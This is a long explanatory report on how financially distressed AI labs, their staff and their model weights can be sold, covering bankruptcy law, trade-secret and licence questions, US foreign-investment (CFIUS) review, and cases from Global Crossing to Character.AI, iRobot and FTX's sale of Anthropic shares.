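# The sale of distressed AI labs, their staff and their model weights to state-backed and foreign buyers

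## What a failing AI lab has to sell, and the ways it can be sold

An AI lab is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier lab is one whose models are among the most capable. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. A lab that cannot pay its debts or fund its operations may have to sell some or all of what it has, which is called a distressed sale. The buyer might be a rival, a fund owned by a foreign government, or a newly registered company that has not disclosed its owners. As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have gone through a distressed sale, so any claims about one are projections from smaller AI companies and other industries.

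AI labs spend long before they earn, and they rely on investors to cover the gap. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) puts the upfront cost of a large language model at hundreds of millions of dollars in many cases. If investors stop funding a lab, it still has bills to pay. Character.AI, a chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by its own account, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law firm's note to clients, cites forecasts of a long run of failures among AI start-ups, partly because the big model developers are absorbing the business of companies that build thin products on their models. That reasoning doesn't apply to the big developers themselves, but they have much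 larger bills, and a fall in funding could put some of them up for sale too.

### What there is to sell

Everything a bankrupt company owns makes up its estate, which the company or a trustee holds for the benefit of the creditors. It is hard to say what an AI lab's estate includes. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that courts have had virtually no cases to learn from.

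The lab's own shares are outside the estate because they belong to founders, staff and investors. A buyer who acquires enough shares controls the company, which keeps its weights, code and contracts, so nobody has to transfer them item by item. Some contracts, however, let the other party end them after a change of control. The company also keeps its debts and lawsuits, so buyers of a company in serious trouble often prefer to buy only the assets they want.

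Selling an AI lab differs from selling a factory because the model weights are a file, and a copy is as good as the original. After the sale, the seller, or anyone who copied the weights along the way, could have exactly what the buyer paid for. *CloakLM* (2026), a computer-security paper on protecting models from theft, puts a competitor's marginal cost of reusing a stolen model at close to nothing.

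Copyright protects films and most software, but it probably does not protect model weights, because copyright needs a human author and the training process generates the numbers. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that by mid-2026 no US court had squarely established copyright in model weights. It also describes a patent as unlikely, since patent law does not cover bare numbers. That leaves trade secret law and contract. Information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Even then, the owner has no claim against someone who reaches the same result independently.

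A lab that is running out of money may struggle to pay for the reasonable measures that trade secret law requires. Distressed companies have often cut their security budgets and let security staff go, as Baker Donelson notes, and may then find it hard to prove that they guarded the secret properly. Legal protection for the main asset can therefore weaken just when the lab needs to sell it.

Contracts also give a buyer of model weights limited protection. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that terms of use bind at most the people who dealt with the AI company. They were writing about the conditions developers attach to models and their output, not about bankruptcy, but the argument applies there too. If a lab licenses its weights to company B on condition that B keeps them private, and B passes them to company C, whoever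 later buys the lab's rights can sue B for breach of contract but not C, which never signed anything. Without a copyright, the buyer would have to argue that C knew, or should have known, that the weights were a trade secret.

Licences that the lab granted before it failed can also complicate a sale. If a bankrupt licensor drops an intellectual property licence, bankruptcy law lets the holder keep its rights as long as it goes on paying royalties. Baker Donelson thinks that this protection likely covers licences to secret model weights, and that a bankruptcy sale generally cannot remove it. So a buyer could pay for a frontier model that a large technology company has already been running lawfully for years.

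Copying can benefit the seller, because an estate can sell overlapping rights to more than one buyer. At Character.AI's auction, one bidder won the platform and its AI models, while Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Much of the legal writing on AI bankruptcies concerns companies that refined someone else's model or rent access to one. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026) discuss those two situations in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* and deliberately leave out debtors that both develop a model and provide it to customers, as frontier labs do. A frontier lab should have a clearer claim to its weights than the companies in this literature.

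The lab's claim to its training data is weaker. Developers took much of that data from the internet, generally without permission, and Henderson and Lemley see no strong claim to own it. Other data came under licences that often allow only the original licensee to use it. A buyer who wants to train the next model will care about the data, though one who only wants to run the finished model may not care much. Copyright covers training code that people wrote, but not code that a model wrote entirely on its own.

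Most labs rent at least some of their computers, and cloud and chip-rental agreements are unfinished contracts. Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company keep such a contract, transfer it to a buyer or drop it, generally even where the contract forbids a transfer. Non-exclusive licences of patents and copyrights are an important exception, because transferring them generally requires the licensor's consent. Courts disagree about how far the exception goes. Some apply a "hypothetical test", under which a company that could not transfer a licence to a third party may not keep it for its own use either, even if it has no plan to transfer it. Others apply an "actual test" and object only to a transfer that someone intends to make. Morgan Lewis lists the Third Circuit among the courts that use the stricter hypothetical test, and that circuit covers Delaware, where Character.AI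 filed. A buyer who needs the lab's computing therefore has to check whether its rental agreements contain such licences, but a buyer with its own data centres does not.

Nobody can sell the staff. A buyer has to offer each engineer a job, and so can every competitor, without bidding in any auction. Disney hired Character.AI's former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, the month before the company filed for bankruptcy, as TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* reported. This matters for the price of everything else, since a model can lose much of its worth if the people who understand it leave. (It also loses worth simply by getting older.)

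If a company's policy on the day it files for bankruptcy tells users that it won't pass their personal information to outsiders, it may sell that information only in two cases. Either the sale must fit the policy, or the court must first appoint a privacy ombudsman, hold a hearing and find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the court held that state privacy laws still apply on top of this rule, and that the rule depends on the formal policy on the filing date, regardless of what else the website had promised over the years.

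### Routes short of bankruptcy

The mildest route is for an investor to sell its shares in the lab. This can happen even when the lab is not in trouble. The money goes to the investor, not the lab.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a lab's key staff and pays to license its technology without buying the lab. Such a deal usually means that something has gone wrong, or soon will. Microsoft made one with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.AI in August. According to OODA Loop, Adept had been valued at $1 billion a year before its deal, and Amazon's payment of about $330 million, together with Adept's remaining cash, was enough to pay back its investors. These deals leave the lab with few of the people who built its technology, and Character.AI carried on that way for two years.

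A lab can also sell itself or its assets out of court. This is quick and private, and the board can choose the buyer. But no judge removes the lenders' claims, so each lender has to agree to release its own, and creditors who think the price was too low can challenge the deal later. A clause that ends a licence when the lab becomes insolvent may also be enforceable outside bankruptcy, as the American Bankruptcy Institute warns, whereas bankruptcy law overrides many such clauses.

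### A Section 363 sale, step by step

A lab with too many creditors to settle with one by one will probably end up in a Section 363 sale, in which a court approves the sale of a bankrupt company's assets. The Character.AI case shows the order of events. Most of the dates below come from *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court notice the company posted on its blog.

1. The company files a petition with the bankruptcy court. Creditors must then stop trying to collect, and under Chapter 11, the part of the code meant for reorganisation, the managers normally stay in charge. Character.AI filed on October 12, 2026.
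2. The company signs an agreement with a first bidder, the stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum for the others. A stalking horse does the early work and may still lose, so it often asks for a fee if somebody outbids it. Disney's agreement bears the date of October 13, one day after the petition, so the two sides had evidently been talking for some time.
3. The court approves the bidding rules, which fix who may bid, by when and on what terms. The judge did this on November 4 and bids were due on November 24.
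4. The qualified bidders meet at an auction, in a room or on a video call, and the company picks a winner and usually a backup. Character.AI scheduled its auction for December 1 and announced the results the next day.
5. The judge holds a hearing and decides whether to approve the sale. General objections in the Character.AI case were due on November 18, six days before the bids, so anyone with a complaint about a newly arrived winner had to wait and raise it at the hearing, which the court moved to December 7 and 8.
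6. The sale closes, and money and assets change hands. Character.AI planned this for about December 31, eighty days after the petition.

Buyers accept this publicity because the court order protects their purchase. *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 363*, the official text of the law on GovInfo, allows the company to sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it if any one of five conditions holds: other law permits it, the holder of the interest consents, the interest is a lien and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property, the interest is in genuine dispute, or a court could make the holder accept money instead. A buyer who acted in good faith also keeps the assets if an opponent later wins on appeal, unless a court had put the sale on hold in the meantime. A buyer of model weights is in an even stronger position in practice, because a judge can order the buyer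 to give back a file but has no easy way to check for copies.

In return, the buyer takes the assets as they are, with few promises from the seller and no recourse afterwards, as Goodwin's *Top 10 Questions About Bankruptcy Sales* (2024) explains. The bid can't depend on further inspection or on finding a loan. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a model works before bidding on it.

The speed of a section 363 sale helps domestic buyers more than foreign ones. If the sale requires antitrust notification, section 363 cuts the waiting period from the usual 30 days to 15, unless the authorities or the court extend it. It does not shorten the review of foreign buyers.

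### Liquidation and lenders

A company that can't afford even an orderly sale can go into Chapter 7, in which an impartial trustee takes over and liquidates the assets, according to Justia's *The Role of the Case Trustee in Chapter 7*. Builder.ai's parent company entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025, but that case was largely about allegations that the firm had exaggerated its AI, so it settled little about how to sell a real model. A trustee can also use section 363, but by then the engineers have probably left and the computing supplier may have cut off service. The trustee, who is unlikely to know much about machine learning, then has to raise money from some storage drives.

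A lender with security over the lab's assets can also acquire them. Outside bankruptcy, it can seize the collateral after a default. A bankruptcy filing stops it from doing so, but it can then bid the debt it is owed in place of cash when the assets are sold. For example, a lender might have a $400 million loan secured on weights that nobody else would buy for more than $100 million. It can bid the full $400 million without paying any cash, and will almost certainly win unless the court limits the bid for good reason. A foreign or state-backed lender could therefore end up owning a model it never set out to buy. It would first have to show that its security covers the weights, and Baker Donelson doubts that they fit neatly into standard descriptions of collateral.

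### Whose distress it is

People sometimes speak of a distressed sale of an AI lab when only one of its shareholders is in distress. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, had to sell its stake in the AI lab Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its weights, staff and contracts throughout. In a case like this, the shareholder's estate sells a block of shares, along with any votes and information rights attached to them.

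When an AI lab is in distress, its model weights can be included in the auction, and the owner may change overnight. This differs from a bankrupt investor selling its stake in a healthy lab, where the buyer of a 5% stake gets no copy of the model. The two kinds of sale are easy to confuse because both can involve a bankruptcy court, a famous AI company and a foreign bidder.

### Who buys, and what for

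A domestic technology company mostly wants the lab's staff and a licence to use what they built. It does not want the lab's debts, and buying the whole lab would invite a merger review. OODA Loop reported that Google and Character.AI considered an outright acquisition in 2024 but dropped the idea because they thought regulators would probably block it.

A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, is more likely to buy shares. It wants a return, and it may also want a relationship that brings its home country computing projects or early access to models. A foreign company is more likely to want the weights, which it can run in its own products, and the engineers, who can teach its own staff. No failing frontier lab has been offered for sale, so how strongly either buyer would want one is guesswork.

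US law can restrict sales to foreign buyers in two ways. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for national security risk. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, and in some cases to share them with a foreign national in the United States.

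Some investors bid through a new company without giving their names. They may only want to run the business or resell it at a profit, but until they are identified, outsiders cannot tell whether the buyer is foreign. In the Character.AI case, a bidder of this kind offered a baseline of $10 million for some of the assets. After a court filing disclosed that its backer was an affiliate of the private equity firm Octave, the judge said on November 24 that he would accept the bidder as a stalking horse, according to Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*.

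## How foreign purchases out of bankruptcy came under US security review

Since 1988 the US president has been able to block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews the deals. Bankrupt companies were never exempt, but some investors saw bankruptcy as a loophole, according to *CFIUS Bankruptcy Foreclosures and Debt Restructuring*, a client note from the law firm King & Spalding. CFIUS had been reviewing bankruptcy sales for years before Congress explicitly confirmed that power in a 2018 law.

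### Three sales before the reform

Global Crossing ran a fibre-optic network in 27 countries when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. That August, two Asian companies agreed to pay $250 million, split equally, for 61.5% of the reorganised business (WilmerHale, 2003). They were Hutchison Whampoa, the conglomerate of Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia), which the government of Singapore ultimately owned.

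US security officials objected to Hutchison's ties to China. Hutchison offered to stay out of daily operations, but that apparently did not satisfy them, and CFIUS extended its 30-day review by 45 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hutchison May Drop Its Deal for Global*. Hutchison, a private company, then withdrew. On April 30, 2003, ST Telemedia (2003) announced that it would take over Hutchison's half and pay the full $250 million. The state-owned ST Telemedia got the whole stake, which suggests that officials cared more about the buyer's country than about whether a government owned it.

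In July, the Los Angeles Times (2003) quoted an analyst who thought ST Telemedia's purchase of Global Crossing would be in real difficulty if the Defense Department opposed it. On September 19, thirteen months after the contract, Bush (2003) told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on the Decision on Investments* that he would not block the purchase. ST Telemedia reported that the Federal Communications Commission gave the last approval and that Global Crossing's creditors received the remaining 38.5% of the company.

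Before that, ST Telemedia and Global Crossing had signed a national security agreement with the FBI and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. In such an agreement, a foreign buyer accepts conditions in return for clearance. This one, which the FCC published with its decision, contains dozens of conditions. The new company had to keep its American network equipment in the United States, and to store Americans' communications, subscriber records and the technical details of how it managed the network only there. It couldn't give a foreign government access to customers' communications or records without the consent of the Justice Department or a US court.

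Other conditions covered visitors, staff and communications with the new majority owner. Visitors to the American network had to apply in writing, normally seven days ahead, and a security officer decided each request. An employee escorted those who were admitted. An outside firm had to screen staff in sensitive jobs, with a financial investigation, a criminal record check and at least three references, and the agencies could run further checks. The company also had to keep, for five years, a record of its written and electronic communications with the owner about security policy, major equipment purchases and some other subjects.

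A similar agreement for an AI lab could confine the model weights to American servers and log everyone who accesses them. A sovereign wealth fund could probably sign it, since an owner can earn money from a lab without access to the weights. A foreign company that wanted the weights for its own products would be buying something it could not take out of the United States.

Hawker Beechcraft, a Kansas aircraft maker, is the least useful of the early cases, although it involved the most money. It filed for bankruptcy on May 3, 2012, and in July it announced a $1.79 billion bid from Superior Aviation Beijing. The machinists' union asked the court to refuse exclusive talks with the Chinese firm, citing national security and its members' pensions (Hegeman, 2012, *Union files objection to Hawker Beechcraft deal*). The court allowed the talks, but they collapsed on October 18, and Hawker Beechcraft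 reorganised on its own.

The evidence suggests that commercial problems, rather than security fears, ended this deal, despite its timing. The military business was never part of the sale, and AIN's *Hawker Beech, Flying Solo Now, Ponders Shedding Jets* (2012) attributes the collapse to a failure to agree on terms. Corporate Jet Investor's *Superior Aviation's bid for Hawker Beechcraft failed in Beijing, not Wichita* cites a person close to the manufacturer who blamed Superior for taking too long. Hawker Beechcraft kept a $50 million deposit, a little under 3% of the price. Such a deposit compensates an estate for the months it spends waiting on a foreign buyer, but an AI lab might need a much bigger one if its engineers were leaving in the meantime.

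A123 Systems, a lithium-ion battery maker in Massachusetts, filed for bankruptcy in October 2012. Johnson Controls, an American car-parts maker, first offered $125 million for the automotive battery unit, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Wanxiang, a large Chinese parts maker that was not state-owned, then won the auction for most of the company at $256.6 million, beating a joint bid from Johnson Controls and Japan's NEC. The two offers covered different assets, but the estate clearly had a financial reason to accept Wanxiang's.

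Dozens of members of Congress objected to a Chinese company acquiring technology that taxpayers had helped to fund, since A123 had received nearly $250 million in support from the Department of Energy. They also raised concerns about A123's military contracts. Johnson Controls reportedly hired lobbyists to encourage their opposition. The court approved the sale on December 11, 2012, on condition that CFIUS agreed (Automotive Fleet, 2012), and CFIUS cleared it in late January 2013. *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale* (Chase, 2013) attributed the news of the clearance to the buyer because the Treasury would not confirm it.

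Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2013), another law firm's note, treats the outcome as strong evidence that CFIUS is not simply a political barrier. That seems fair, but the parties had also removed the most sensitive part of the business from the sale. Navitas Systems, an Illinois company, bought A123's government business separately for $2.25 million, less than 1% of the total. Cleary Gottlieb thinks the parties probably did this to make clearance easier, but could not tell whether the idea was theirs or the government's.

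Selling the government business separately, as was done with A123, might not work for a frontier lab. A123's government work was a small business that someone else could buy and run. If a lab serves its government customers with the same model as everybody else, the foreign buyer would still get the model weights used for the government work.

### What Congress changed in 2018

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) was the first overhaul of the CFIUS laws in more than a decade. In a provision now in the U.S. Code, Congress told CFIUS to write regulations clarifying that "covered transactions", the deals it has legal power to review, include those arising from a bankruptcy or any other default on debt. CFIUS did so in a note to its definition of the term, which FindLaw reproduces.

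Under the provision, CFIUS can review a bankruptcy sale only if it could review the same sale by a financially healthy company. According to Skadden (2019), FIRRMA did not significantly change how the committee handled bankruptcies, because it had always reviewed acquisitions that came out of them. The provision did remove the argument that a court's approval of a sale makes CFIUS review unnecessary.

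Other parts of the act matter more for AI companies. Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review only deals that could give a foreigner control. Rules that the government published in the Federal Register in 2020 extended its reviews to some minority investments. FIRRMA also introduced compulsory filings, gave CFIUS more resources and required it to have a process for finding deals that nobody reported.

### Which AI deals CFIUS can review

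CFIUS can review any purchase that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business, whether that business is a frontier lab or a ten-person start-up that sells a chatbot to dentists. Control means the power to decide important matters for the business, directly or indirectly, even if the owner never uses that power.

A minority investment is reviewable only if the target belongs to one of three groups, which the regulations call TID businesses, for technology, infrastructure and data. The first group develops "critical technologies", which mostly means items on the export control lists, so whether a lab's models put it in this group depends on how export law treats model weights at the time. The second group deals with critical infrastructure. The third holds sensitive personal data about US citizens that someone could exploit to threaten national security, and a company whose customers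 confide in a chatbot could well hold such data.

The investor must also get a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, access to technical information that isn't public, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Financial results don't count as technical information. The committee probably can't review a foreign fund's purchase of 5% of an AI lab if the fund receives only the annual accounts, but it may be able to if the fund also gets a board observer.

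Investors can't easily avoid review by putting someone else's name on the purchase, because the regulations treat any arrangement designed to evade review as a covered transaction. In one of the regulations' examples, a foreign company secretly gives money to a US citizen, who buys all the shares of a US business on its behalf. The committee can also look at who is behind a newly registered company that bids in a bankruptcy.

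### When a buyer has to file

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for many buyers. The federal rule *Mandatory declarations* (eCFR) requires it in two situations, both of which apply only to TID businesses.

The first rule concerns foreign governments. The parties must file if one foreign state has a substantial interest in the buyer and the buyer is acquiring a substantial interest in the target, unless the state is among the few the regulations exempt. Congress left the exact thresholds to the committee but barred it from counting a voting interest below 10% as substantial. A sovereign wealth fund, from the Gulf or anywhere else, has to check this rule first.

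The second concerns export controls. The parties must file if the target develops a critical technology and would need a US licence to export it to the buyer or to certain of the buyer's owners. In one official example, the target could export to the buyer's country without a licence, but the parties must still file because a citizen of another country, for which a licence is required, owns 25% of the buyer's voting shares. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a filing is compulsory when a bidder won't disclose its owners.

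An exception lets a fund avoid filing if its manager is not foreign and its foreign investors have no power over its decisions. A good deal of foreign money could reach an AI lab this way without a filing, although a foreign investor who also receives the lab's technical information loses the exception.

When filing is compulsory, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. They can send either a full notice or a declaration, a short form that generally runs to no more than five pages. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form.

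Buyers who don't have to file with CFIUS often have good reason to do so anyway. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen the case only if someone gave it false or incomplete information, or if someone seriously broke a security agreement and no other remedy would do. These limits don't protect a buyer who never filed.

### How long it takes

A full notice starts a series of deadlines. The first three rows below come from the U.S. Code as amended by FIRRMA. The president's 15-day limit predates FIRRMA, since WilmerHale described the same limit in 2003.

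| Stage | Time limit | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS comments on the notice or accepts it | 10 business days, if the parties agree that the deal is a covered transaction | An incomplete notice |
| Review | 45 days from acceptance | A government shutdown |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 days | A shutdown, or one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances |
| President's decision, if CFIUS refers the case | 15 days | |

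A case that goes to the president for a decision takes up to 105 days from acceptance, or 120 with the extension. The parties can withdraw a notice with the committee's permission and resubmit it, which adds time.

If a deal could give a foreign government control of a US business, CFIUS must continue into the second 45-day period unless the Treasury and the agency leading the case jointly decide, at senior level, that the deal will not harm national security. A state-owned buyer of an AI lab should therefore expect the process to take about 90 days, even if nobody strongly objects.

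These deadlines fit badly with a bankruptcy auction. Character.AI left thirty days between its auction and its planned closing, which is shorter than the first stage of a full review. A foreign bidder can try to start early, as Wanxiang may have done. It had reportedly sought control of A123 in August 2012, two months before the bankruptcy, though Cleary Gottlieb could not establish how much Wanxiang had already discussed with CFIUS. Otherwise the estate has to fund the company during the review. The review can therefore decide an auction even if CFIUS objects to no one, because a creditor might reasonably prefer $80 million from an American buyer this month to $100 million from a foreign buyer that is due in the spring and may never arrive.

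### HieFo and a purchase undone after twenty months

Closing quickly and hoping that nobody notices is a risky alternative. On April 30, 2024, EMCORE, an American maker of navigation equipment, sold its digital chip business and related wafer operations to HieFo for about $2.9 million. The chips use indium phosphide and go into telecoms equipment, data-centre connections and networks for AI. It was an ordinary sale of a business line, not a bankruptcy sale.

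HieFo looked like a domestic buyer because it was a Delaware company that began as a management buyout. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) names its founders as Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore. HieFo took over equipment, contracts, intellectual property and inventory at a site in Alhambra, California, and rehired key scientists, engineers and operators. It says it inherited more than forty years of work on these chips.

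HieFo did not notify CFIUS before closing. Duffy, Slack and colleagues recount in *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* that the company filed only after the committee's team for unreported deals investigated the sale. CFIUS and HieFo could not resolve the committee's concerns. On January 2, 2026, twenty months after the sale, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up everything it had bought, on the ground that a Chinese citizen controlled the company. That control made HieFo a foreign person for CFIUS purposes, despite its Delaware registration.

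The Treasury cited the risk of access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and the risk that HieFo might divert chip supply away from the United States. The order gave HieFo 180 days to sell, until July 1, 2026 according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026), unless CFIUS extended the deadline. Until then HieFo had to certify every week that it was complying, and its staff could not let outsiders see the assets or the related records and computer systems. CFIUS could inspect the premises, audit the computers and interview employees.

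Mayer Brown calls such an order rare, which suggests that the committee doesn't pursue every small deal. But this purchase drew scrutiny even though the price was only $2.9 million and the buyer acquired assets instead of shares. The law firm Paul Weiss concludes from the case that distressed companies' sales out of a restructuring or bankruptcy can attract CFIUS scrutiny if they offer a path to sensitive capabilities or data. A buyer who closes without clearance can't assume that the government won't act later.

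Twenty months of foreign ownership is worrying when the asset is a frontier model, because copies of a file are so hard to trace. The buyer could send the weights abroad in the first week and still comply fully with a later divestment order. CFIUS can reverse the ownership of a model after closing, but it can reliably keep the weights from leaving only if it reviews the sale before closing.

### Control through debt

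A foreign company can also become the owner by lending money or buying an existing loan. Wu (2026) describes the general danger in the defence industry, where private equity firms have bought more than 1,500 contractors over two decades, largely with borrowed money. Wu treats bankruptcy itself as a national security risk because heavy debt makes default and foreclosure more likely.

Under the CFIUS lending rule (also on FindLaw), a foreign loan to a US business is not by itself a covered transaction, even if the lender takes security over the assets. The committee will accept a filing only once a default or similar event creates a significant possibility that the lender will gain control, or equity with the kind of access described above. But CFIUS may treat a loan that comes with board seats or a share of the profits as an investment from the start. The rule also makes an exception for a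 foreign bank in a lending syndicate if the bank can't act against the borrower without the American lenders, or if it has no lead role and has accepted limits on its power.

One example in the rule resembles the situation of a failing AI lab. A US company borrows from a foreign bank, defaults and files for bankruptcy. The bank has the only secured claim, which is worth more than the company's main assets. The transfer becomes reviewable at that point because the bank will probably end up owning those assets.

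iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, went to a foreign owner by this route. Larkin recounts in *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad* that Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 but gave up in January 2024 because it saw no way to get European Union approval. Another potential buyer withdrew in October 2025. By then iRobot owed its Chinese manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, about $161 million, $91 million of it overdue.

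In November an affiliate of Picea bought iRobot's main secured loan from the investment firm Carlyle. About $191 million was outstanding, and Bloomberg Law's *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy Risks Loom* (2025) reported that iRobot had not disclosed whether Picea got a discount. Picea now held both the secured debt and the largest unpaid supply bill, so it could dictate the terms of any rescue.

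On December 14 iRobot filed a prepackaged bankruptcy, meaning it had asked creditors to vote on the plan before going to court. Picea turned $180 million of the loan into 95% of the new shares and $74 million of the supply debt into the other 5%. The old shareholders got nothing. Ordinary suppliers were due to be paid in full, so the Picea affiliate was the only creditor whose vote the plan needed, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*, an account based on the court filings. There was no auction in which an American company might have outbid Picea.

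Two members of Congress asked the Treasury on January 8, 2026, to review the takeover. Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026) reported that on January 20 the government told the court that CFIUS might examine the deal, and that a review could affect its timing, its terms and whether it happened at all. The judge confirmed the plan on January 22, and it took effect on January 23, forty days after the petition.

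It is unclear what CFIUS decided, if anything. Foreign-investment approval was a condition for the plan to take effect, so the parties presumably either had clearance or waived the condition. CFIUS filings are confidential by law, and the committee does not appear to have announced a decision. If it never cleared the deal, it can still open a review, as it did with HieFo.

Picea accepted conditions on data that resemble parts of the Global Crossing agreement. iRobot agreed to keep Americans' data in the United States under a new American subsidiary, which *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary* (Demaitre, 2026) also describes. An independent US-based monitor was to oversee the arrangement. The conditions protect customer data such as maps of people's living rooms, but they do not keep iRobot's own technology, including about 1,825 patents, from the new owner.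 If an AI lab were sold on the same terms, its users' conversations would be protected but the buyer would still get the model.

By the time CFIUS can review a foreign lender's claim, the company has usually run out of money and other buyers have had their chance to bid. CFIUS can still say no, but the company may then be liquidated. Officials would have more options if they could review the debt when a foreign company buys it, but the lending rule generally prevents this.

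### What CFIUS cannot reach

Hiring is the biggest gap in CFIUS review for AI. The committee reviews acquisitions, investments and some purchases of land, but not job offers. If an AI lab fails and a foreign company recruits thirty of its engineers one by one, CFIUS has nothing to review. The HieFo case was different because HieFo bought a business and rehired its people as part of the same move. Export controls may still restrict what the recruited engineers can pass on to a foreign employer, but another part of the government enforces them.

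CFIUS's authority over licences is less clear than its authority over purchases. A foreign company that buys a lab's weights, code, contracts and equipment together has probably acquired a US business, and HieFo lost its purchase on much the same facts. A company that takes only a non-exclusive licence to a copy of the weights acquires no shares or control, and the lab carries on as before, so CFIUS might have to show that the parties designed the licence to evade review. There is no published CFIUS case about model weights.

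CFIUS also has no role when a foreign bidder reads a lab's technical documents before an auction and then decides not to buy, because an investment in the legal sense requires an equity interest. Its powers cover only US businesses. If a lab in Paris or Toronto failed and had no American operations, a foreign buyer would have to deal with the French or Canadian government. Some governments, including China's, have their own review powers.

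## Gulf state funds as buyers, from the FTX bankruptcy to 2026

The US government can force a foreign investor to give up its stake in an American AI company even if the investor never sought control. In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture capital fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain Neuromorphics, a Silicon Valley start-up that designed AI chips inspired by the brain. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early backer of Rain. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) cites unnamed sources who said that CFIUS reviewed the investment and told Prosperity7 to unwind it. The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, an American investment firm.

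CFIUS gave no public reason. Bloomberg linked the case to American worries about Gulf funds with close ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars in the energy sector. The order probably rested on the committee's power over some non-controlling investments, which EnterpriseAM mentions in its account of the case. As with HieFo, the deal's small size did not protect the investor. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* reports that OpenAI later acquired patents from Rain after an acquisition fell through.

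### How Abu Dhabi bought into Anthropic

Four months after the news about Rain, an Abu Dhabi state investor agreed to buy a far more valuable stake in Anthropic, a frontier lab, from the estate of FTX. FTX had paid $500 million for shares in the lab in 2021, the year before the exchange collapsed. Anthropic itself was healthy and growing.

FTX tried and failed to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023, partly because the buyers' due diligence took so long, according to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*. The delay did not harm the creditors. By February 2024, when bankruptcy judge John Dorsey approved a new attempt, the stake was about 7.8% of Anthropic and worth more than $1 billion. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that FTX first had to reach a compromise with a group of customers who had objected.

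On March 22, 2024, the FTX estate told the court that it had buyers for about two thirds of its Anthropic stake, for a total of $884 million. The deadline for objections was April 1. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reports that ATIC took 16,664,167 shares for just under $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million of shares, funds managed by Fidelity bought about $44 million, and about twenty other buyers took the rest.

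These figures work out at about $30 a share. About two months later the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares, also at $30, for $452 million. The venture capital firm G Squared bought the most in that round, about $135 million worth, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. In total FTX's creditors received about $1.34 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. ATIC bought more than a third of the shares FTX sold, or roughly 3% of Anthropic at the time.

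CNBC reported on the day of the court filing that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors, and one of CNBC's unnamed sources said executives had cited national security. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*, which relays the report, adds that Anthropic was still considering other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala. Some headlines got this wrong, including one from FinanceFeeds that said Emirati investors were blocked too, although the article names Mubadala as a possible buyer.

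Anthropic, not CFIUS or the court, therefore seems to have decided to exclude the Saudis. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which also draws on CNBC, Anthropic's founders had the right to reject investors but weren't involved in running the sale. Executives at a private company thus treated two Gulf monarchies differently on security grounds and didn't publish their reasons.

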